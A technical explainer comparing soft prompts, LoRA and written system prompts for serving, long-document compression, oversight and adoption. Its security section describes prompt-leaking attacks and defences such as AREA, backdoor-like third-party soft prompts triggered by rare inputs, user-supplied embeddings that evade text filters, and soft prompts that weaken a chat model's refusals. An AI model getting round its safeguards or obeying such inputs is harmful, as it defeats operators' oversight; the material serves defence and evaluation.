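Merging works badly for a provider with many customers. It either has to keep a full copy of the model for each one or keep adding and subtracting corrections. Two systems from 2023 largely removed the soft prompt's advantage in batching by leaving the matrices unmerged:

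$$(W_0 + BA)\,x = W_0 x + B(Ax)$$

The term $W_0 x$ uses the same weights for every customer, so the server can compute it for the whole batch together. Only the matrices $A$ and $B$ differ between customers. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and a rank of 8, computing $B(Ax)$ takes 65,536 multiplications, compared with 16.8 million for $W_0 x$.

In *Punica* (2023), each graphics processor holds one copy of the base model and loads only a LoRA's small matrices $A$ and $B$ when a request needs them, so a new customer's model can start quickly. The scheduler sends requests to processors that are already busy, even if they are serving other LoRAs, because a larger batch makes better use of the hardware.

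*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) keeps all the LoRAs in main memory and copies to the graphics processor only those the current batch needs. While that batch runs, the system fetches the LoRAs that queued requests need for the next one. The LoRAs share a pool of memory with the key-value caches, which stops unusable gaps from forming. The researchers tested the system with rank-8 LoRAs for Llama-7B on one A100 processor, using random inputs and outputs of 8 to 512 tokens. The table gives the requests completed per second.

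| Number of LoRAs | S-LoRA | Separate merged models | Hugging Face's library |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.05 | 2.04 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 7.99 | Out of memory | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 7.64 | Out of memory | Not tested |
| 2,000 | 7.61 | Out of memory | Not tested |

Going from 5 LoRAs to 2,000 reduced throughput by only 5%. The decline levels off because a batch holds a limited number of requests, and so a limited number of different LoRAs. With ranks of up to 64, the loss was 10%. The table doesn't show how much slower S-LoRA is than the base model alone, since even the first row includes the extra multiplications. In a separate test, merging was faster with one LoRA but slower with more than two, because the system spent too much time switching between them.

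In the 8-billion-parameter example, a rank-8 LoRA on the attention matrices takes up 13 MiB on the graphics processor, almost the same as the 12.5 MiB cache of the 100-vector prompt. The LoRA's file is 17 times as large as the prompt's, but that no longer matters once the server has loaded it. The LoRA adds about 14 million operations per token, while attending to the prompt's 100 extra positions adds 52 million. Both are tiny compared with the 16 billion operations per token for the model's own weights.

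Soft prompts kept one engineering advantage. A server that handles ordinary prefixes already has most of the functions needed to serve a trained prefix, whereas S-LoRA and Punica required new software that runs efficiently on graphics processors. Developers who use such a system don't have to repeat that work, though.

### Trained prefixes for long documents

The savings from a shorter prefix grow with the length of the text it replaces. Mu, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, trained a language model to compress a prompt into a few "gist" tokens, whose cache the server can then reuse. During training, they restricted which positions could attend to which, so that information from the prompt had to pass through the gist tokens. The training changes the model's weights, so gist tokens aren't soft prompts in the strict sense, but the model can compress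 a new prompt without another training run. The method compressed prompts by a factor of up to 26 and reduced the number of operations by up to 40%, but the time per request fell by only 4.2%.

Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, aimed at texts of 100,000 tokens and more, such as a company's annual report or a set of patient records. A cartridge is a trained prefix, as in prefix tuning, that stands in for the key-value cache of one particular text. Eyuboglu and colleagues first trained cartridges to predict the text word by word. The cartridges memorised it almost perfectly with 107 times less memory than the full cache, but the model then answered other kinds of question about the text badly. They replaced this with a procedure called self-study:

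1. Set the cartridge's starting values to the keys and values that the model computes for the first $p$ tokens of the text. On the medical records, this gave an accuracy of 55.3%, compared with 29.9% when training started from random numbers.
2. Cut out a passage of 512 to 4,096 tokens.
3. Show the passage to the model with a general instruction, such as to ask a question about it or request a summary. A second copy of the model, which also sees the passage, answers.
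4. Train the cartridge until the model, with the cartridge in place of the passage, assigns nearly the same probabilities to each token of this conversation:

$$\min_Z \sum_{(x,\,c)} \sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\Big(\Pr(\cdot \mid c, x_{<i}) \,\Big\|\, \Pr(\cdot \mid Z, x_{<i})\Big)$$

Here $Z$ is the cartridge, $c$ is a passage and $x$ is a conversation about it. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are equal. This is the same idea as distilling a system prompt into a single vector, but the model generates the questions as well as the answers.

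On average across the benchmarks, cartridges matched the quality of the full text with 38.6 times less memory, and a server working at full capacity produced 26.4 times as many tokens per second. The memory reduction varied with the text, from about 10 times for patient records to 100 times for research papers. A cartridge also let Llama-8B use a 484,000-token book about Kalamang, although the model's context window holds 128,000 tokens.

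Cartridges also beat LoRA, scoring 4.5 points higher on translation from Kalamang when both used about 0.6 GB of memory. As the trained parameters grew from about 0.15 GB to 1 GB, accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell from 54.7% to 45.3% with LoRA, but only to 54.3% with cartridges.

### Why length and reuse change the sums

A 120,000-token document needs a cache of 14.6 GiB in the 8-billion-parameter example, almost as much memory as the model itself. Prefix caching avoids processing the document again, but the cache still has to be in memory while the model answers. Attending to the document also takes 63 billion operations for each new token, four times as many as the model's weights require. For the 2,000-token system prompt, that share was 6%.

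Sharing also helps less, because different users often ask about different documents. An 80 GB processor has room for the model and four such caches, but it could hold more than 150 cartridges at the average compression that Eyuboglu and colleagues report. A long cache also slows text generation. In their tests on an H100, a newer processor than the A100, Llama-8B's maximum rate of text generation fell by a factor of 77 when the context grew from 1,000 to 120,000 tokens.

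Training a good cartridge for the same model took about 30 minutes on eight H100s, or four H100-hours, which would cost $12 at an assumed $3 per H100-hour. A cartridge saves about 117,000 positions per question, so at GPT-6 Luna's cached price, it would pay for itself after about 10,000 questions. The 100-vector prompt would need about 630,000 requests to recover the same $12. Zweiger and colleagues found training much more expensive, at about 15 H100-hours (about $45) for a 60,000-token text, even with a smaller model. At fifty-fold compression, recovering that cost would take about 77,000 questions.

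Even 10,000 questions is a lot for one patient's records, though not for a popular product manual or a large company's code. The developer must also retrain the cartridge whenever the text changes, which makes it a poor fit for code that programmers edit every day. Some of the training could run overnight on otherwise idle processors.

A company with hundreds of documents would want a cartridge for each and a way to combine them. Eyuboglu and colleagues had successfully combined pairs of separately trained cartridges. Hardalov and colleagues tried combining 20, one for each patient record, with Qwen3-8B. Accuracy was 73.6% with only the right patient's cartridge loaded, but 26.0% with all 20, which was lower than the 37.5% the model reached with no records. Training each cartridge with others present raised accuracy with all 20 loaded to 77.8%. This training takes about 551 MiB of memory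 per 1,000 positions, because the optimiser stores gradients and averages for every trained value. Compression also reduced accuracy on financial reports full of tables, from 66.8% with the right report's text to 45.0% with a cartridge one-twentieth as long.

A cartridge can also worsen a model's answers to questions unrelated to the cartridge's document. Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues (2026) found in *Cartridges++* that loading a cartridge hurt models' general knowledge and instruction following more than the full document did. The models also attributed more of their answers to the irrelevant document, sometimes with invented quotations. The earlier general-knowledge test had compared small cartridges with large ones, so it couldn't show how models with a cartridge compare with models without one.

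Laguna and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is to mix unrelated questions into the training data and train the cartridge to leave the model's normal answers unchanged. Making these questions 1% of the data already helped, and 5% reduced accuracy on the document little or not at all. The second is to compare each incoming question with the training questions and remove the cartridge if they are too different. This check was correct more than 90% of the time, but when a question needs the cartridge, the model has to process the question twice before it starts to answer. The check wouldn't help with a soft prompt that replaces a system prompt, because the system prompt has to apply to every request.

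Training may not be the cheapest way to get a small cache, however. Zweiger and colleagues compress a document's cache without gradient descent. For each attention head, they keep a small subset $S$ of the original keys and give each one a weight $w_j$, chosen so that the subset attracts as much attention as the full set did:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{T} e^{q \cdot K_k} \approx \sum_{j \in S} w_j\, e^{q \cdot K_j}$$

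Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the document, and $q$ runs over queries collected while the model repeats the text. The method then calculates new values for the kept keys by least squares to keep the head's output nearly the same. For a 60,000-token text and a 12-billion-parameter model, the fastest version took about 15 seconds on one processor and the most accurate took about 12 minutes. At fifty-fold compression, the method was more accurate than cartridges on questions about short stories and articles. Cartridges did better on patient records at hundredfold compression, at which a subset of the original keys may no longer be enough.

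## Security and oversight

A company that deploys a model has to control who changes the model's instructions and find the cause when it misbehaves. Both jobs are easier when the instructions are text than when they are trained vectors. However, trained vectors can also protect a written system prompt or help a developer test what a model can do.

### Tracing a fault to a sentence

On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, telling the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and most final answers to 100 words or fewer. Staff had tested the line for several weeks and found no harm. Users had been complaining about worse answers since early March, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, the last of which was this line. Engineers found the line by removing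 lines from the prompt and measuring the effect of each with a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop on two models, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

In July 2025, xAI investigated in the same way after its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that a code update had brought back some old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. xAI removed instructions and tested the result until it had narrowed the cause to three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and the other two were instructions to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human.

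Reading the prompts would probably not have prevented either incident, because a limit on answer length and an instruction to match someone's tone both look harmless. The text was more useful afterwards, because the engineers could remove individual sentences and explain the cause to the public.

An engineer can also look for the cause of a fault by removing a soft prompt's vectors one at a time. But if the fault disappears without vector 37, the engineer still doesn't know what that vector made the model do. Training adjusted all the vectors together, so removing one may also damage behaviour unrelated to the fault.

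### Review and publication

Review before release works only if nobody can bypass it. In May 2025, someone changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation, and Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) reports that the change bypassed xAI's code review. xAI then tightened the process and began publishing the prompts. After its own incident, Anthropic decided to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model and to release riskier changes gradually. It also built tools to make the changes easier to review and audit.

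The Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight AI companies in November 2025. Anthropic and xAI published system prompts for their main products, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba did not. Anthropic had started publishing its prompts in August 2024.

Publishing system prompts lets outsiders compare versions. For *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026), Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, loaded Anthropic's published prompts into a version-control program, which shows which words differ. Anthropic had greatly expanded the section on child safety and added rules for users who show signs of disordered eating. It had also deleted a sentence saying who the US president was, which a model with more recent training data no longer needed. Willison could make this comparison without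 access to the models' weights.

The published record is incomplete, though. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model, the one it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It uses other, unpublished versions elsewhere. Willison found that the descriptions of Claude's tools were also missing, and got them by asking the model. xAI's record had a more serious gap. Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* points out that the line about political correctness appeared nowhere in the published history of Grok's prompts, which xAI was updating by hand. In 2026, Willison called Anthropic the only major laboratory to publish the system prompts of its chat products.

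GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* explains that companies that sign the European Union's code must include the system prompt in their reports on models with systemic risk. A company that used a soft prompt could submit the vectors, but regulators would learn little from them without also running the model.

The table compares the main checks for a system prompt, a soft prompt and changed weights.

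| Check | System prompt | Soft prompt | LoRA or full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the instructions before release | Yes | No | No |
| See which rule changed between versions | Yes | No, only that numbers changed | No, only that numbers changed |
| Search automatically for banned wording or passwords | Yes | No | No |
| Trace a fault to a sentence | Often | No | No |
| Control who can change the file and restore an old one | Yes | Yes | Yes |
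| Test behaviour before release | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monitor the model's outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Reviewers can partly make up for an unreadable prompt by reading its training examples. If a shop trains a soft prompt on 1,000 conversations, a program can search them for forbidden promises, and a person can check the 60 that concern refunds. These checks show what the shop tried to teach, but they don't reveal what the vectors encode. Verbalisation methods, which describe the vectors in words, can add hints, but a fluent description may be wrong or omit an important rule.

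The last two columns are identical, so these checks give a developer no reason to choose LoRA over a soft prompt.

### Soft prompts from other suppliers

A developer who downloads a soft prompt adds an outside component to every request that uses it, much like a programmer using someone else's code. The supplier could have trained the vectors to do the advertised task well but behave differently in rare cases, such as when a request mentions a particular company. Ordinary accuracy tests would miss this unless they included such a case. Checking which vocabulary words are nearest to the vectors would not help either, as Khashabi and colleagues showed with their misleading prompts.

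A digital signature can prove who made a soft prompt file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the maker was honest. The developer therefore has to test the prompt on unusual inputs, watch the model's outputs in use, and limit what it can do without approval. Training the prompt in-house is safer still, and costs little for a small model.

Text prompts from strangers are risky too, as Agrawal and colleagues showed with harmless-looking facts about honey and dolphins, but a reader could at least notice that such facts don't belong in a mathematics prompt. A third-party LoRA is as unreadable as a soft prompt and probably more dangerous, since changing a model's weights can add new skills more easily than a prompt can. Tampered soft prompts also have fewer potential victims, because each one works properly only on the model it was trained for.

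### User-supplied vectors in vLLM

A company can use its own soft prompts without accepting vectors from users, which would be riskier. A text message can contain only tokens from the model's vocabulary, and a filter can check it before the model processes it. *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, a documentation page for the popular open-source model-serving program vLLM, notes that a model can also process embeddings that don't match any token in its vocabulary. A user who can submit vectors directly can therefore send inputs that no one could type and that a text filter can't read. If the model's weights are public, the user can also use gradients to search for vectors with a desired effect.

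Vectors also reach the server as a data file, which its software has to unpack correctly. In November 2025, NVD's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of security flaws, described a failure at this step in vLLM, which didn't check user-supplied prompt embeddings thoroughly enough before loading them. A malformed file could make vLLM write outside the memory set aside for the data, which could crash the server and might let an attacker run code on it. The flaw affected versions from 0.10.2 up to, but not including, 0.11.1. OSV's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025), an entry in another public database, rates its severity 8.8 out of 10, or "high".

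Version 0.11.1 switched the feature off by default but left the flaw in place for anyone who switched it back on, according to OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026). Version 0.13.0 added the missing check. In August 2026, *CVE-2026-73557* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, reported that simultaneous requests could interfere with the check and let a malformed file through. In July, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-55514* (2026) described a separate flaw that could let an authorised user crash the server by sending embeddings to certain models.

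| Published | Problem | Severity | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Crash, possibly running an attacker's code | 8.8 (high) | 0.11.1, by switching the feature off |
| January 2026 | Same flaw when the feature is on | 8.8 (high) | 0.13.0 |
| July 2026 | Crash with certain models | 7.1 (high) | 0.24.0 |
| August 2026 | Simultaneous requests get past the check | 6.3 (medium) | 0.26.0 |

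The scores for the 2025 flaw and its January follow-up use an older version of the severity scale, so the numbers in the table aren't strictly comparable. All four problems were ordinary programming errors that better code could fix, and none came from the effect of trained vectors on a model. Developers who support this input still have to deal with such errors, even though few customers use it. vLLM has dropped its separate feature for stored soft prompts but still accepts prompt embeddings. Its documentation includes the warning "Only enable this flag for trusted users!"

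### Leaked system prompts

System prompts have a security problem of their own, since users can often get the model to reveal them. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 200 applications on each of six commercial platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and ByteDance's Coze. The researchers sent each application a set of known attack messages, ten times each. They confirmed leaks with the developer where possible. Otherwise, they counted a leak only if the application revealed consistent text in at least seven of ten attempts and two researchers agreed that it was the prompt.

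By this standard, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications leaked, or 89%. The rate ranged from 81% to 93.5% across the platforms. About 52% of the developers whose prompts leaked had included an instruction not to reveal them. Every leaked prompt contained enough information for a competitor to copy the application, and 1.6% contained secrets such as access keys. One travel planner's prompt included a mapping service key that anyone could have used at the developer's expense.

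A program that searches text for keys could have found that key before release. A soft prompt would hide the key from users, but also from the reviewers' program. Developers can keep keys in the server's code instead. The wording of a system prompt may not need much protection, since Anthropic publishes its own system prompts.

Yang and colleagues compared successful and failed attacks on three open models to explain why instructions against leaking fail. In successful attacks, the model's attention shifted from the defensive instruction to the user's message, starting with the first word of the answer. Attention scores differed only slightly between successful and failed attacks, but the softmax exponentiates the scores, which magnifies small differences. The shift is correlated with successful attacks, but it may partly result from processing that had already led the model to comply.

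### Trained vectors as a safeguard

Using trained vectors for safety instructions is an older idea. Zheng and colleagues found in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (2024) that written safety prompts make a model more likely to refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. They turned the safety prompt into trainable embeddings and trained them to make the model more likely to refuse harmful requests and less likely to refuse harmless ones. This made the safety prompts more effective on eight models without reducing general performance.

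Later researchers used trained vectors against other attacks. DefensiveToken protects against prompt injection, where someone plants instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. PromptObfuscation replaces the text of a system prompt with a soft prompt, so there is no text to leak. SysVec puts vectors into the model's middle layers for the same purpose.

Yang and colleagues' own method, AREA, keeps the system prompt as text. It adds a written instruction not to reveal the prompt, then a soft prompt $s$, and then the user's message. Training adjusts $s$ to minimise a sum of three losses:

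$$L(s) = \lambda_t L_t(s) + \lambda_b L_b(s) + \lambda_u L_u(s)$$

The attention loss is $L_t = -\log\big(A_{\text{def}} / (A_{\text{usr}} + \varepsilon)\big)$, averaged over harmless questions. $A_{\text{def}}$ is the average last-layer attention from the first word of the answer to each token of the defensive instruction, $A_{\text{usr}}$ is the same average for the user's message, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. $L_b$ is low when the model answers an attack with a fixed refusal sentence. $L_u$ is low when the answers to harmless questions stay close to those the model gives without the defence. The weights $\lambda$ set the balance between protection and usefulness.

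The limit on relative attention doesn't rule this out, because it holds for the first layer and $L_t$ concerns the last. In a left-to-right model, $s$ can't change how the model processes the defensive instruction, which comes before it, but it can change how the model processes the user's message and how the answer attends to both.

Yang and colleagues trained on 200 general questions and 20 attacks, then tested with 50 system prompts, 200 attacks per model and about 5,000 harmless questions. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 10. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

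| Defence | Leakage (lower is better) | Answer quality | Similarity to undefended behaviour | Training time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction only | 6.14 | 7.64 | 7.32 | None |
| PromptObfuscation | 1.12 | 5.34 | 5.16 | 38.6 minutes |
| SysVec | 1.11 | 4.36 | 5.58 | 29.7 minutes |
| AREA | 1.40 | 7.13 | 6.87 | 9.2 minutes |

AREA prevented nearly as much leakage as the methods that remove the text, and reduced answer quality much less. A filter that checks the model's outputs for leaks stopped far fewer on this model, with a leakage score of 5.85. Its answer quality of 5.57 was slightly better than PromptObfuscation's but well below AREA's. Monitoring outputs is possible with any kind of prompt, but it isn't always effective.

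The low quality of PromptObfuscation raises the question of whether a soft prompt can fully replace a system prompt. Yang and colleagues argue that a limited set of examples can't cover everything a complex system prompt controls. Dong and colleagues' distilled vectors lost almost nothing, but their training used the kind of questions the prompt was meant for. PromptObfuscation was trained on general questions, which may account for some of the difference.

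Yang and colleagues also tried both defences on three agents, one of which had a long system prompt full of rules. PromptObfuscation made that agent much less reliable, while AREA left its behaviour about the same. However, the software framework accepted only text, so the researchers had to convert the trained vectors to tokens first. The test is therefore better evidence of how hard soft prompts are to deploy than of how well they work.

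System prompts can still leak with AREA. The researchers simulated an attacker who repeatedly refined messages using feedback on which answers came closest to the real prompt. After 90 rounds, the similarity in meaning between the answers and the prompt had risen to about 0.67 out of 1, mostly through paraphrases. A real attacker wouldn't have this feedback. Each system prompt also needs its own soft prompt, so a developer who edits the system prompt may have to retrain the soft prompt.

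### Counting vectors to measure a capability

*Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (Nordby, 2025) uses soft prompts to estimate how easily a model could be made to do something, such as give dangerous help. Testers usually try written prompts, but if these fail, a prompt they didn't try might still work. Gradient descent searches more thoroughly because it can use the model's internals. Nordby prefers soft prompts to LoRA for this purpose because LoRA changes the model's weights, which might add an ability the original model lacked.

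The measure is the smallest number of trained vectors that brings the loss on a task below a chosen threshold $T$:

$$C(M, D, T) = \min\{\, n : L(M, D, n) \le T \,\}$$

$M$ is the model, $D$ is the training data and $L(M, D, n)$ is the loss after training with $n$ vectors. The behaviour is easy to reach if one vector is enough, but it may be impossible to produce through the model's input if no number is enough. When there is no obvious threshold, Nordby looks for the point where adding another vector brings almost no improvement.

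Nordby tried this on small models from the Pythia family. The table shows the loss with different numbers of vectors. The chess results are for a model with 160 million parameters, and the other results are for one with 410 million.

| Task | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict ordinary text | 2.64 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |
| Repeat a one-token string | 19.8 | 0.158 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0 |
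| Repeat a nine-token string | 15.5 | 2.82 | 1.82 | 0.557 | 0.002 |
| Predict the token eight steps ahead | 12.3 | 7.48 | 7.26 | 7.16 | 7.10 |
| Find a path across a grid | 3.69 | 1.08 | 0.635 | 0.544 | 0.588 |
| Predict chess moves | 2.40 | 1.66 | 1.41 | 1.20 | 1.01 |

As Nordby expected, the vectors didn't help with ordinary text, because the model's original training had already optimised it for that. Repeating one token took a single vector, and a longer string took many more. In the pathfinding task, the model had to write out moves around obstacles on an eight-by-eight grid. Small trained networks took the desired number of wasted and invalid moves as input and produced the vectors for this task. The improvement levelled off at about 16 vectors.

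For chess, the loss kept falling, reaching 0.91 with 1,024 vectors, and the players' ratings determined the vectors. Even then, the model struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby suggests that the vectors drew on scattered abilities to imitate the format of chess notation, without any real skill at the game. A falling loss can therefore make a capability seem within reach when it isn't.

Nordby ran everything on one consumer graphics card and had to stop most runs before they converged. That may be why 64 vectors did worse than 16 at pathfinding, when they should have done at least as well. The best training settings also varied with the task and the length of the prompt. A high vector count can therefore mean either that the behaviour is hard to reach or that training went badly. Failure to produce the behaviour doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability.

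Comparing models is also difficult because vector sizes differ. A vector has 512 numbers in the smallest Pythia model Nordby used and 1,024 in the largest, so the same number of vectors gives the larger model twice as many trained values. Needing only a few vectors doesn't prove that a model already had the skill either, since Genewein and colleagues got a soft prompt to work on an untrained transformer.

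Nordby trained soft prompts to make the chat version of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, predict ordinary web text again. Without vectors, the chat model's loss was 0.025 higher than its base model's. With 64 vectors for each model, the difference was 0.009, so by this measure the vectors undid roughly two thirds of the change from fine-tuning. With its vectors, the chat model still tended to write dialogues, but in sample conversations it was far more willing to go along with questionable requests. A user who can only type can't submit such vectors, but anyone with the weights can, and so can a customer whose provider accepts embeddings.

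## What products and serving software show

Soft prompts seem to be rare in practice, but nobody has counted how many deployed systems use them, because most companies don't publish how they adapt their language models. The available evidence is counts of public files and code, a study of deployed agents, and the decisions of a few companies and software projects to add or drop support. Most of this evidence suggests that soft prompts are rare, though much of it doesn't measure use directly.

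### Counts of public files and code

In *Beyond LoRA*, Hugging Face estimated how popular different lightweight training methods are in three places. One is its Hub, where developers share models, each usually with a descriptive page called a model card.

| Place | Sample | LoRA's share | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model cards on the Hub that mention exactly one lightweight method | 20,834 cards | 98.4% | 325 cards in total |
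| An outside site for image-generation models | 10,000 files, including 7,485 from identified lightweight methods | 95.0% of the 7,485 | LoCon 363 files, DoRA 11 |
| Code on GitHub that imports a method from Hugging Face's library | Not reported | 71.3% | LoHa 3.7%, AdaLoRA 3.5% |

Soft prompts can account for at most 325 of the 20,834 model cards, or 1.6%, and those 325 also cover dozens of other methods. The GitHub count gives a looser limit. LoHa and AdaLoRA, which both change the weights, came second and third, so no single kind of soft prompt can make up more than 3.5% of the results. But the methods further down the list together made up more than a fifth of the results, and could include several kinds of soft prompt.

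The image site provides little evidence about soft prompts for language models. Image generators can use something similar to a soft prompt, a trained word vector that represents a visual concept, but Hugging Face doesn't say whether any of the 2,515 unidentified files contained such vectors.

All three counts cover only what people made public. A company that trains a soft prompt for its own support assistant has no reason to upload it, though the same is true of a company that trains a LoRA. An uploaded file may also have no users. The counts compare lightweight methods only with one another, so they don't show how many developers use a system prompt and train nothing.

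Soft prompts are more common in research. *Beyond LoRA* covers public files of every kind, while *A Systematic Literature Review of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Large Code Models* (2025) covers published studies of programming tasks. LoRA was the most common method in those studies too, with 35 applications, but prompt tuning was also used frequently. Researchers often include an established method as a baseline, so its appearance in a paper doesn't mean anyone would choose it for a product.

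Recent technical guides treat soft prompts as a minority choice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) labels LoRA "Standard" and both prompt tuning and prefix tuning "Niche", on the grounds that prompt tuning is weaker on complex tasks and that prefixes use up context. These labels are the guide's judgement, not the result of a count. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) says that LoRA also works with models that don't generate text from left to right. That is a weak reason to prefer LoRA, because most deployed language models do generate from left to right, and researchers have trained soft prompts for BERT, which doesn't.

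### A study of deployed agents

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed picture of what developers do. It covers agents, systems in which a language model carries out a task over several steps, often with software tools. It draws on interviews with 20 teams and 306 survey responses from people who build agents, all gathered between April and November 2025. Its main survey results come from the 86 responses about systems in pilot use or full production.

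Their headline figure, that 70% of the agents rely on prompting an off-the-shelf model instead of tuning its weights, comes from the interviews, where 14 of the 20 teams did this. Of the other six, five used supervised fine-tuning (two consistently and three only for some clients), and one used a model trained by reinforcement learning. If the 20 teams were a random sample, this result would be compatible with a true share of about 46% to 88%.

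The sample wasn't random, however. The researchers began with teams in their own professional network and then widened the search. Most of the teams were in the Americas. They recruited survey participants through a conference, a meetup, an online course and social networks. Pan and colleagues describe the results as qualitative evidence of how developers work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

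The survey also asked how teams write their system prompts, and 53 of the deployed systems answered:

| How the team writes the system prompt | Share of 53 systems |
|---|---|
| By hand | 34% |
| By hand, with help from a language model | 45% |
| With an automatic prompt optimiser | 9% |

The paper discusses these results under the heading "Prompt Tuning Strategies", which here refers to text prompts, so a reader searching for that term could mistake the results for figures on soft prompts. The main results give no separate figure for soft prompts. Even if none of the 20 interviewed teams used them, a random sample of that size couldn't rule out that up to about 14% of teams do.

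Most of these teams would have had trouble using a soft prompt anyway, since 17 of the 20 relied on closed models, whose weights they could not download. Ten teams named Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's models. The three teams with open models chose them because they had large workloads or rules against sharing data.

Automatic optimisers of text prompts are also rare. About five of the 53 systems use them. GEPA and similar methods have produced large gains in some experiments and work on closed models, so low adoption doesn't show that a method performs badly. Pan and colleagues report that teams preferred methods that they could control and understand and that let them make changes quickly, and suspect that automatic optimisers add engineering work.

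The interviews also suggest why teams avoid training. Teams said that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning take a lot of work and that a new version of the model can force them to retrain. Two teams found that existing models met their needs. These answers concern changes to the weights, but a new model version can also force a team to retrain a soft prompt. Text prompts don't completely avoid problems with new versions either. One team kept an old model running because its agent didn't work properly with the newer one.

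Most of the agents had little to gain from a shorter prompt. About half used prompts of fewer than 500 tokens. Replacing 500 tokens with 100 vectors saves 400 positions, compared with 1,900 for the earlier 2,000-token example. With that smaller saving, at GPT-6 Luna's price for cached tokens, a developer would need 25 million requests to recover $100 of training costs. Two thirds of the systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and the interviewed teams considered the cost of running a model negligible next to the cost of the experts it assisted. Cost and response time matter more for a high-volume chatbot, but the study included few systems that had to respond in real time.

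### IBM adds and removes prompt tuning

According to ITPro's *IBM unveils new generative AI enhancements for watsonx*, IBM announced a tool called Tuning Studio in 2023 for watsonx.ai, its platform on which companies build and run AI applications. The tool was due in the third quarter of that year and would use prompt tuning to adapt models.

Customers could train a soft prompt without writing training code. According to IBM's *Prompt tuning*, they supplied pairs of inputs and desired outputs and chose settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Training could start from the customer's own text or from random values. The product then presented the result as a tuned version of the model, so customers could use a soft prompt without handling its vectors. IBM's *Choosing a foundation model to tune* reports that training on 10,000 examples took 3 hours and 25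 minutes with the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5-XL.

On 19 December 2024, someone writing on behalf of a client asked IBM to offer prompt tuning on every eligible model. The request, *Allow to use the Prompt Tuning feature from the Tuning Studio* (2024), explains that the client wanted to use new models as soon as they came out, but the tool's menu listed only a few. The reasons it gives for wanting prompt tuning are that it was a quick way to improve on a written prompt, needed little time and computing power, and didn't require help from data scientists. IBM's public page still listed the request as "Under review" after the feature was gone.

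IBM deprecated prompt tuning on 19 June 2025, meaning that it planned to withdraw the feature. It announced this in *What's new for watsonx as a Service*, a log of changes to the cloud version, along with the deprecation of Flan-T5-XL and Granite 13B Instruct v2, the only two models that still supported prompt tuning. IBM already offered LoRA on newer models, Granite 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, but customers had to write code to use it, whereas they could still use prompt tuning through an easy-to-use tool.

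On 25 September, IBM added QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the frozen model at lower precision to save memory. It withdrew Flan-T5-XL from its shared service on 15 October. According to the same log, it removed prompt tuning from every region the next day. Eight days later, it extended LoRA and QLoRA to Toronto and Sydney.

The version of watsonx.ai that companies install themselves followed with v2.3 on 15 December (Tripathy, 2025, *Watsonx.ai v2.3 is now generally available*). Upgrading would delete all existing prompt tuning deployments, according to IBM's *What's new and changed in watsonx.ai*. The release also replaced prompt tuning with LoRA and QLoRA in Tuning Studio.

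In January 2026, IBM's *Methods for tuning foundation models* listed only full fine-tuning, LoRA and QLoRA, and noted that full fine-tuning was not available for models in watsonx.ai. IBM's *Prompt tuning* page, however, still described prompt tuning as deprecated and due for removal at a later date. IBM's general introduction, *What is prompt tuning?*, also remained online.

IBM gave no reason in these announcements. The timing is consistent with IBM never extending prompt tuning to its newer models, then dropping it when the last two supported models became obsolete. It's unclear why IBM didn't extend it. Few customers may have used it, LoRA may have given better results, or supporting two methods may have cost too much. The 2024 request shows that at least one client wanted more prompt tuning, but not how large the demand was.

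### vLLM removes stored soft prompts

Some of the engineering for soft prompts in vLLM, the open-source serving program, also came from IBM. Swapnil Parekh, who worked at IBM Research on the software that ran models for watsonx.ai, contributed the feature, and vLLM included it in version 0.5.2 in July 2024. An operator could then store many soft prompts on one server and choose one for each request, as with LoRA.

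Parekh, in *Inside a Fast-Moving Inference Engine*, describes three complications:

1. The keys and values that the server caches for a user's text depend on the soft prompt in front of it, so a cache computed without the soft prompt is wrong when the prompt is present.
2. The scheduler has to know which soft prompt belongs to each request in a batch.
3. A server with thousands of soft prompts can't keep them all in the graphics processor's memory, so it needs a rule for which to remove. Parekh's version removed those that had gone unused for longest.

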